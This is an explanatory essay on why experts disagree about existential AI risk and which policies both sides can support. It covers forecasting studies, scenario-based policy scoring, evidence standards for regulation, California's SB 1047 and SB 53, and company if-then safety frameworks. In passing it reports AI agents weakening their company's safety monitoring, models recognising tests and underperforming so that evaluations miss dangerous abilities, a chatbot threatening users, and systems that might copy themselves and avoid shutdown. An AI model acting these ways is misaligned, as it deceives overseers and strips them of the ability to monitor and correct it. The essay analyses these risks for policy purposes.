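*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

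Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting all kinds of events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by the wider effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common. Because the researchers deliberately picked people who disagreed, the results can't show what experts in general believe.

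For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online. Every two weeks, one person from each group met on a call and tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. From start to end, the median estimate of the risk fell from 25 to 20 percent among the concerned and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI had started getting from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

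Each group could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theories without real examples deserve little weight. The concerned participants thought that nobody knew how to solve alignment and that competition would make companies careless. They also argued that a capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

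### Why one answer would not close the gap

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds, and made forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent.

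A small expected change is partly a matter of arithmetic. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the event in the crux, a consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later:

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance that they will later put it above 1 percent. Sceptics can therefore be open to evidence and still not expect to change their minds.

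The report gives an example of a fairly informative question for each side. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent considers an event with a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate rises to 3.4 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.4 percent. A concerned participant who puts the risk at 25 percent considers a reassuring event, also with a 20 percent chance. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7 percent. These would usually be different events. The most informative questions for the sceptics concerned lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power, while those for the concerned group were mostly about alignment research. Money spent on answering one group's main question might therefore do little to persuade the other.

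Progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes for both groups. This matters because abilities are the easiest thing to measure and much of the public argument is about them.

The two groups were closer on the distant future. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned participants saw a 40 percent chance. But the concerned participants' median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether society will have decades or centuries to adapt. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned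 group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on most continents.

Widely different estimates may also call for the same policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* quotes a sceptic who thought that a 1 percent chance of AI killing most people called for the same response as a 25 percent chance. With about 8 billion people alive, even the sceptics' median of 0.12 percent implies an expected toll of almost 10 million deaths. That would justify many inexpensive precautions, but not necessarily a long halt to development.

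### Forecasts that keep moving

The two groups' past accuracy gives no reason to trust one more than the other about 2100. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament with 169 participants, and it later scored their forecasts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did equally well overall, and that both underestimated AI progress.

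Surveys of researchers have also shifted towards earlier dates for human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. It is unclear how much of this shift reflects what researchers have learned, because forecasters have long tended to place such AI about 15 to 25 years ahead.

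The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same people repeatedly over three years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the panel's median expert gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) an 80 percent chance of arriving this century and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The definition required a system to beat most professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The 2050 median was 24 years away, just as the 2047 median was in 2023. This looks a little like the old habit of predicting AGI at a fixed distance in the future, though the surveys used different definitions and asked different people.

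The panel also forecast the length of the longest software task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, which METR measures by how long the task takes a human expert. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

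The wording of such questions needs care. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its November 2025 post launching the panel, after a reader pointed out that it had misreported a question about scenarios. The question had asked people to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, not how likely that progress was. The AGI question similarly asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists.

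Forecasters have also disagreed about whether AI will speed up its own development. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a 20 percent chance, and superforecasters an 8 percent chance, that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Forecasters put the chance at 18 percent if AI systems could outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

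Some later evidence points towards acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, from November 2026, METR calculates that OpenAI's basic measure of how badly its models predict unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. AI speeding up its own development would produce this pattern, but so could new human ideas or more computing power.

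### What two opposing camps agreed on

In April 2025, two widely read works gave very different accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That November, members of both camps published a joint statement in *Asterisk* magazine, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft after a workshop where participants had tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the near future.

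The two sides still disagreed about how strong AGI could arise. They defined strong AGI as systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans at almost any task. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen saw current systems as its forerunners and expected progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would need long experience of the real world as well as laboratory work, which would limit how fast it could develop. They also put less weight on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and expected people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

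Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved and that tests would often miss misaligned behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor thought other controls on AI systems would help to manage its effects. The *AI 2027* group agreed that they would help with weaker systems, but expected them to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman.

Despite this, the two camps supported several policies together:

- developers of the most advanced systems should have to disclose their safety measures, and explain why they believe their systems are safe
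- independent auditors should test systems during and after training
- governments should strengthen protection for whistleblowers, and independent researchers should have legal protection for safety work
- governments should hire technical experts and track what companies are building
- current AI should have no autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions
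- governments should watch for very rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret

Both sides could support these measures for different reasons. Someone who expects an explosion in AI abilities needs audits and whistleblowers to find out that it has started. Someone who expects gradual change can use the same information to deal with fraud, accidents and misuse. Most of these policies are therefore low-regret whichever side is right.

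Only a handful of people signed the agreement, from two camps that both take AI very seriously, and they left out the hardest details. For example, an audit could mean anything from a published report to a veto on release, so two people who both want "auditing" may be supporting quite different laws.

### How the shared forecasts have fared

Both camps thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on all the main existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that prediction is doing well so far. One of these benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, contains difficult questions from many fields, and the best system scored 8 percent on it in early 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 74.2 percent for a model that could use tools.

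Another of the statement's forecasts, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, has already failed. In September 2026, Live Science reported, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. In December, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem. Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check every step of a proof without an experiment, and the two camps had expected AI to be more useful where people could verify its work. But these are still new discoveries, made more than two years before the forecast's date.

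The camps had also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date was then 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, all later than their medians when they published *AI 2027*. A year later, their group, the AI Futures Project, moved its forecasts much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reported a unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast could change again if that estimate is wrong.

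The slow spread of AI through the economy fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. Fortune reported in December 2026 that only a quarter of American businesses used AI. Slow adoption in offices can happen alongside impressive laboratory discoveries, and both camps had expected roughly that combination before strong AGI.

Unlike the debate over COVID-19's origin, some debates about AI clearly do shift with new evidence. People changed their forecasts twice in under two years because they had new models and measurements to examine. But evidence has been accumulating fastest on what AI can do, which was a weak crux for the participants in the 2023 experiment. A system that proves a famous theorem may be safe or unsafe. Faster progress mainly changes how long governments have to prepare.

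### Testing forty policies against five futures

The statement shows which measures a few people could agree on. Another way to look for common ground is to imagine several futures and ask whether a policy would help in each. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, did this for the European Union in CFG's *AI Preparedness*. It used five futures:

- Plateau: progress slows, and society has time to adapt.
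- Big AI: a few companies dominate.
- Arms Race: rivalry between the United States and China pushes safety aside.
- Diplomacy: a serious incident, or convincing evidence of danger, leads governments to cooperate.
- Takeoff: AI automates its own development.

CFG began with more than forty policies. Seven staff members independently scored each one from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged in which futures it would be especially useful or might backfire. They said how confident they were in recommending it and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty policies that seemed useful across the futures, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. It flagged a policy as potentially controversial if three or more staff members saw serious disadvantages in particular futures. The table gives CFG's verdicts on five of the twenty.

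| Policy | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire AI experts into government | Valuable | Important | Essential | Vital | Essential |
| Fund basic AI safety research | Valuable | Important | Critical | Highly valuable | Essential |
| Make data centres easier to build | Valuable | Essential | Critical | Important | Critical |
| Build ways to verify AI agreements | Less urgent | Moderate value | Essential | Essential | Important |
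| Prepare taxes for job losses | Less urgent | Important | Important | Useful | Critical |

Hiring experts is the most convincing example of a measure that suits both sides. A government needs competent staff to write sensible rules even if it expects slow progress in AI, and needs them more if it expects rapid progress. A Dutch advisory council spent three and a half years on a 500-page AI report that, according to CFG, did not mention large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. CFG recommends pay close to industry levels, with safeguards against officials favouring their former employers.

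Building data centres faster is a much less neutral choice. CFG points out that Europe has only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power and depends heavily on American suppliers. But CFG was judging what would strengthen Europe's position, and a policy can do that in all five futures while making an arms race or a takeoff more dangerous for everyone. Someone who thinks companies are already building AI too fast would see extra computing power as a drawback.

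The method has other weaknesses. The seven scorers all worked for the organisation that had written the scenarios, and CFG accepts that their judgments are partly subjective. The scores don't include estimates of what each policy would cost or achieve, so nobody can tell whether a policy is close to the best choice in each future or merely better than nothing, which is what robust decision making tries to find out. CFG also warns governments against picking single items, because the policies support one another, yet it scored them separately and acknowledges that the method misses those connections. The summary's list of the six most urgent measures includes hiring experts and making models harder to misuse, but the conclusion's list replaces these with simpler digital regulation and a stronger position in semiconductors.

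CFG also left out policies that depended heavily on one scenario or faced prohibitive political opposition. That is reasonable for a practical list, but it would tend to exclude a halt to AI development before anyone had considered whether one was necessary. Policymakers can therefore use the test to find useful preparations, but not to judge whether those preparations would be enough.

### RAND's "no-regret" steps and the Rideout strategy

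RAND, which developed robust decision making, has also looked for policies that suit different AI futures. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six types of national strategy and proposes several "no-regret steps" as a starting point for any of them. Mazarr has separately recommended that countries build AI competence in government, teach AI skills widely and cut public-sector bureaucracy, according to a RAND newsletter. Expert panels described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also agreed strongly on "no-regrets" actions to improve preparedness.

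As with laboratory reforms, the AI measures called "no-regret" are actually low-regret. The label is a bigger problem for larger plans, because it can hide a decision about which risks matter most.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry that governments will race to build AGI because they expect the first country that has it to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on the Cold War, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that falling behind for a while would be less frightening and an attack less tempting. Their aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep as many options open as possible.

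Resilience is useful in many futures. Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), argues that AI accidents may become routine because companies are adding unpredictable systems to already complex networks. A country that limits the damage could eventually gain more from AI than one that developed it first. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND crisis exercise about a "robot insurgency", in which participants also wanted resilient infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, and a detailed response plan, all in place before the crisis.

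But the Rideout strategy isn't neutral between the two camps, because Frelinger and Mueller explicitly reject restricting the pace of progress. A related essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, bases its approach on the assumption that the transition will happen in many accumulating steps rather than one sudden event. If so, governments can absorb a shock, learn from it and prepare for the next one. If AI research accelerates as Kokotajlo's group expects, they may have too little time between shocks to do this. Strong infrastructure is also little help against a system that nobody can control or recover from.

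Cibralic (2026) takes a stricter position in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, also written for RAND, arguing that a country should first exclude strategies that carry too much catastrophic and irreversible risk, and only then weigh its own advantage among the rest. This would rule out accepting a serious chance of losing control of AI in order to win a race. Governments would still have to decide how large a chance counts as serious, and a sceptic and a concerned expert would probably disagree about that.

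### Where agreement ends: pausing or halting development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal. In September, chatbot subscribers had sued several of the companies for the opposite reason, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported.

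The warnings are good evidence that some executives take the danger seriously, but they don't show how large it is. A court also wouldn't be well placed to decide how long a halt should last or what evidence would justify ending it.

The case for a halt is strongest for someone who accepts the *AI 2027* group's view that alignment is unsolved, other safeguards will fail against superhuman systems, and competition discourages caution. If that is right, companies could report more carefully and still be building something that might permanently escape control. A pause could give researchers time to find a solution while people still have the power to use it.

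Opponents of a halt can point to the benefits everyone would lose. Both camps in the joint statement thought it generally good for AI to spread through the economy, because of its immediate benefits and because people learn about its risks by using it. A halt would also delay medical and scientific discoveries, a loss that is easier to take seriously after the mathematical results of 2026. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the real world limits AI's pace anyway, society would give up these benefits to prevent an explosion that would not have happened.

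An example with invented figures shows why people can agree on audits but not on a pause. Suppose a one-year pause would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by a tenth, but delay advances that would have saved 5 million lives. Suppose an audit law would reduce the risk by only a fiftieth, and do harm to society equivalent to the loss of 100,000 lives. With 8 billion people alive, the effects are as follows.

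| | Lives saved if the risk is 20% | Lives saved if the risk is 0.12% | Cost in lives | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit law | 32 million | 192,000 | 100,000 | 0.06% |
| One-year pause | 160 million | 960,000 | 5 million | 0.6% |

Both groups in the 2023 experiment should support this audit law, while only the concerned group should support the pause. But a sceptic who thought there was a 5 percent chance that 20 percent was the right figure would have an overall estimate of about 1.1 percent, and should support the pause too. Opponents of the pause therefore have to be very confident in their low estimate, or argue that a pause would cost much more or achieve much less than this example assumes.

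The second argument is strong. An American court order wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that China's best downloadable model was only about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. A halt by five American companies might soon leave less cautious developers in the lead. Even an international pause could fail, as in one version of CFG's Diplomacy scenario, where secret development continues during a pause and trust breaks down. Both camps in the joint statement considered rapid secret progress dangerous, so a badly monitored pause could produce one of the outcomes they most want to prevent. The concerned group would have the most reason to oppose a pause that raised the risk by a tenth instead of lowering it.

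If researchers made no progress on alignment during a pause, and companies then carried on as before, the pause would only delay most of the danger.

### Would the shared measures be enough?

If the sceptics are right, transparency, audits and expert officials, along with ordinary law and new rules as problems appear, would probably be enough to manage most of the risk. These measures would not be enough if the *AI 2027* group is right. A government can learn from disclosures that a system is becoming dangerous, but someone then needs the power to stop it. The joint statement doesn't propose such a power, and with AI improving quickly there might be no time to create one.

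Even the limits both camps agreed on may be hard to keep. Both wanted no autonomous AI control of technology companies or critical systems. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. CFG recommends AI-powered cyber defence across critical infrastructure because human defenders are too slow, but acknowledges that a faulty or compromised defensive system would itself be a valuable target. A defence that must act before people can approve its actions is hard to reconcile with a ban on autonomous control.

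The shared measures could still make a later pause more practical. Auditors could identify which systems to pause, and whistleblowers could report companies that ignored the pause. CFG's proposed verification tools would track where developers use advanced chips and keep tamper-evident records of training, so rivals could check each other's promises. CFG considers these tools less urgent if AI progress slows, but still worth building while the stakes are low. They are useful both to people who want a pause now and to people who only want to be able to impose one.

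The two sides might also agree on a law that paused development only after a system was shown to be dangerous, for example by being able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics in the 2023 experiment would take the danger more seriously if they saw a real demonstration like this. Because sceptics think catastrophe unlikely, they should see little harm in such a law, and people who expect the warning to come should value it. The agreement could still fail if the two sides interpreted the test differently, as Rosenberg and colleagues suggest they might. A sceptic might imagine a system that met the criteria only on a technicality, while a concerned participant imagined one resisting a powerful government. On the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, the two sides might have only about a year to agree on the details of the test.

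## How much evidence AI regulation should require

Almost everyone in the AI debate wants evidence to guide policy, but they disagree about how much a government needs before it acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that are useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to the danger. The best AI systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and carry out.

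Some of the missing evidence would take years of research to produce, but some is already in test results and training records that companies do not share.

### The case for a high standard

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most expensive AI models. It would have required developers to send safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to switch their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

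Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected partly because it covered only large models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public false confidence. He also wanted any law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

The trajectory analysis that Newsom called for when he vetoed SB 1047 would show where AI capabilities are heading. Researchers can do one before anybody is hurt, so he wasn't demanding proof of harm. He also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, pointed out that the bill mainly required developers who spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing. Newsom's veto message itself called for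 safety protocols, which is hard to reconcile with his rejection of the bill.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would require more evidence. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with other computer systems. He also argued that past alarms had come to little. People called OpenAI's early GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, he wrote, yet companies had since run far more powerful models for years with minimal effect on security. Casado has money at stake, and told Fortune (2024), "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias."

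Marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond existing technology, is a sensible test for misuse. If a chatbot only repeats information about a pathogen that is already in library books, restricting the chatbot protects nobody. The test works less well for the fear that people will lose control of an AI system, because no older software provides a baseline. GPT-2's harmlessness is also weak evidence that far more capable systems are safe.

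The evidence Casado wanted has since arrived in cybersecurity. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. A legislature following Casado's advice would have started work on the problem only then, sixteen months after his article.

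Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wanted a "high evidentiary standard" for "highly committal policy", and warned that a significant law could do more harm than good if legislators didn't understand the risks it addressed. But they also recommended more transparency, an early-warning system for dangerous models and possibly a registry of capable ones. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that many people who called for "evidence-based" policy at the time were sceptical of catastrophic risk, and that the phrase often implied not acting on such risks until more was known about them.

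### Skewed evidence and manufactured doubt

In the best-known reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that policy needs evidence but argue that the existing evidence is skewed. They conclude that a government that responds only to what researchers have already documented will systematically neglect some dangers.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can spot a model that insults a group of people more easily than one that describes the same group in subtly worse terms. And a record of success can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those missions had made engineers more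 willing to dismiss warnings.

Many AI researchers work for the companies that regulation would affect or have taken funding from them, which adds to the problem. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 call had industry affiliations that the article didn't list. One was a vice president at Meta and others had co-founded AI companies. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but didn't name them.

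All this is a good reason not to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of safety, but it doesn't show how large the undocumented dangers are. The evidence can also overstate the danger, since misbehaviour in safety researchers' artificial tests may not happen in ordinary use.

Casper and colleagues also accuse some industries of manufacturing doubt. Companies facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change promoted biased science and insisted that nobody knew enough to act. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run its campaign of delay and later broke with the company. He concluded that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

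The comparison with tobacco is only partly fair. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the companies were trying to obscure it. Nobody has comparable evidence on AI catastrophe, so a request for more may be honest, though it would be hard to distinguish from a cynical one. Commercial interests can also favor regulation. Casado worries that established companies will use safety rules to shut out competitors. A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

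### Process rules before limits

Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to apply different standards of evidence to substantive and process regulation. In food regulation, for example, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding of AI can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive limits, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing information.

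A cheap rule can be worthwhile at a much lower probability of danger than an expensive one, as with the audit law and the pause in the previous section. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a danger will cause $100 billion of damage if it is real. A reporting rule would cost $50 million and prevent 1 percent of the damage, and a limit on releasing new models would cost $20 billion and prevent 30 percent. The reporting rule is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real is above 5 percent, while the limit on releases needs a chance above about 67 percent. A legislator would therefore be wrong to demand equally strong evidence for both.

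Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures of the first kind. Governments could set up institutes to study AI risks and require developers to register their most advanced systems, even those they never release. They could also require developers to assess the risks of those systems, pay an independent party to do the same, and report serious incidents promptly. Other measures would protect whistleblowers or make developers document their security and their procedures for shutting a system down.

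Lawyers commonly warn companies not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a design flaw can later lose the company a lawsuit. Without a legal duty to record risks, a careful company may be worse off in court than one that never looked for them. Casper and colleagues propose reversing this incentive by letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen measures and the United States one, and nobody had adopted the courtroom comparison.

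### How far the two sides converged

In July 2025 the dispute quickly narrowed when the same seventeen researchers and three others published a second article, in *Science*. They acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries had exploited scientific uncertainty, and told policymakers not to remain idle while evidence was thin. Rishi Bommasani, the lead author, said in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* that policy should speed up the production of evidence "to avoid being paralyzed" by the lack of it.

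The group now wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require major companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and track harm after release. It also proposed legal protection for independent researchers, because testing whether a model will help with a crime often requires tricking it into doing so, which usually breaks the company's terms of use. This time the article listed its authors' business interests.

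Most of these proposals overlap with Casper and colleagues' fifteen measures. But the *Science* article gives more weight to marginal risk, and it proposes incentives to test models, whereas Casper and colleagues would allow a legal requirement.

California followed a similar path. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that after the veto Newsom turned to Fei-Fei Li, one of the seventeen researchers, and other experts for the trajectory analysis he wanted. Their final report strongly emphasised transparency, and according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the senator who had written SB 1047 used the report's findings to expand a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The demand for evidence had delayed legislation by exactly a year from the veto and led to a milder law that the governor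 was willing to sign.

### Are process rules really cheap?

Casper and colleagues reply to complaints about burden by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. That probably answers the complaint for companies of that size. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) advised developers affected by SB 53 to prepare a safety framework and an incident reporting procedure, and perhaps to revise their employment agreements and internal reporting channels, all of which is work for a compliance team.

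The $50 million in the invented example would cover ten companies spending $5 million each. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so each would spend less than 1 percent of its revenue. Spending $5 million could ruin a start-up. Process rules are therefore cheap partly because legislators exempt small companies, and the case for them weakens quickly if the cost rises. If the reporting rule in the example cost $500 million, it would be justified only if there were at least a 50 percent chance that the danger is real.

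A threshold based on computing power can exempt models that matter. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds on the grounds that a badly set one would merely make some companies do unnecessary paperwork, but that is true only if it covers too many models. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Such models may not need the safety report that the law requires before release. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore also applies to SB 53, which he signed in its place.

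Procedural rules can have substantive effects too. If a law requires an outside assessment before release and only a handful of firms can do the work, developers will in effect have to wait for permission. Required paperwork can also reassure people without protecting them, because a developer can fill in a risk assessment without looking hard for risks, especially if finding one would create legal trouble.

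The other common complaint is regulatory creep, the fear that reporting rules will lead to restrictions. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens, but reply that if it does, it will be because the reported information persuaded policymakers to go further, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information.

Events in 2026 tested this reply. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department agreed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. In June an executive order created a voluntary system for the government to examine top models up to 30 days before release, but expressly ruled out licensing. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An analysis in Lawfare that October called the result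 a licensing system in practice.

Export controls are a separate legal power, so the testing agreements may not have caused the withdrawal. But Casper and colleagues assume in their reply that citizens can see the evidence and judge what officials do with it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing system. When the government keeps the findings secret, outsiders can't tell whether evidence or politics led to a restriction.

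### If-then commitments

Neither group of researchers said exactly what evidence would justify a substantive limit. If-then commitments are an attempt to settle that in advance. Bommasani and colleagues had asked in 2024 for a "blueprint" that would match possible discoveries to policy responses, so that people who disagreed about what was coming could still agree on what to do if it came. AI companies already make promises of this kind in the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI's works roughly as follows:

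1. OpenAI names the abilities it will watch for: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself.
2. It sets two levels of danger. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented new ones.
3. It tests new models against these levels.
4. If a model is High, OpenAI must add safeguards and security controls. If it is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard.

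Developers commonly then check how much risk remains with the safeguards in place.

In 2025 several companies added stronger safeguards to new models as a precaution because they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a threshold in their safety frameworks. OpenAI did this with GPT-5. Doubt alone was enough to trigger a moderate, reversible measure, which seems right. Halting development would cost far more and should require stronger evidence.

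People can dispute whether the conditions in these promises have been met, as they could with the law in the previous section that a dangerous demonstration would trigger. Anthropic's 2025 framework called for stricter protection if a model could meaningfully help novices to create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. A company under commercial pressure may disagree with a biosecurity expert about how much help is meaningful, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before release. AI companies typically don't use numerical limits, although aviation and nuclear regulators often do.

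The tests can also miss the danger. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the tests detect that ability 70 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance is still about 3 percent. If the model recognises the test and underperforms, the tests might detect the ability only 20 percent of the time, and a clean result would lower the chance only to about 8 percent. Experimenters have observed such underperformance, and models have become better at telling tests from real use.

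Finally, a company can revise its promise. Several developers rewrote their frameworks in 2025, in some cases to add new dangers such as misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI's April 2025 version allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that the overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully, and would announce any such change. Even so, the promise is weakest under intense competition, when the public would most need it.

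### American rules in December 2026

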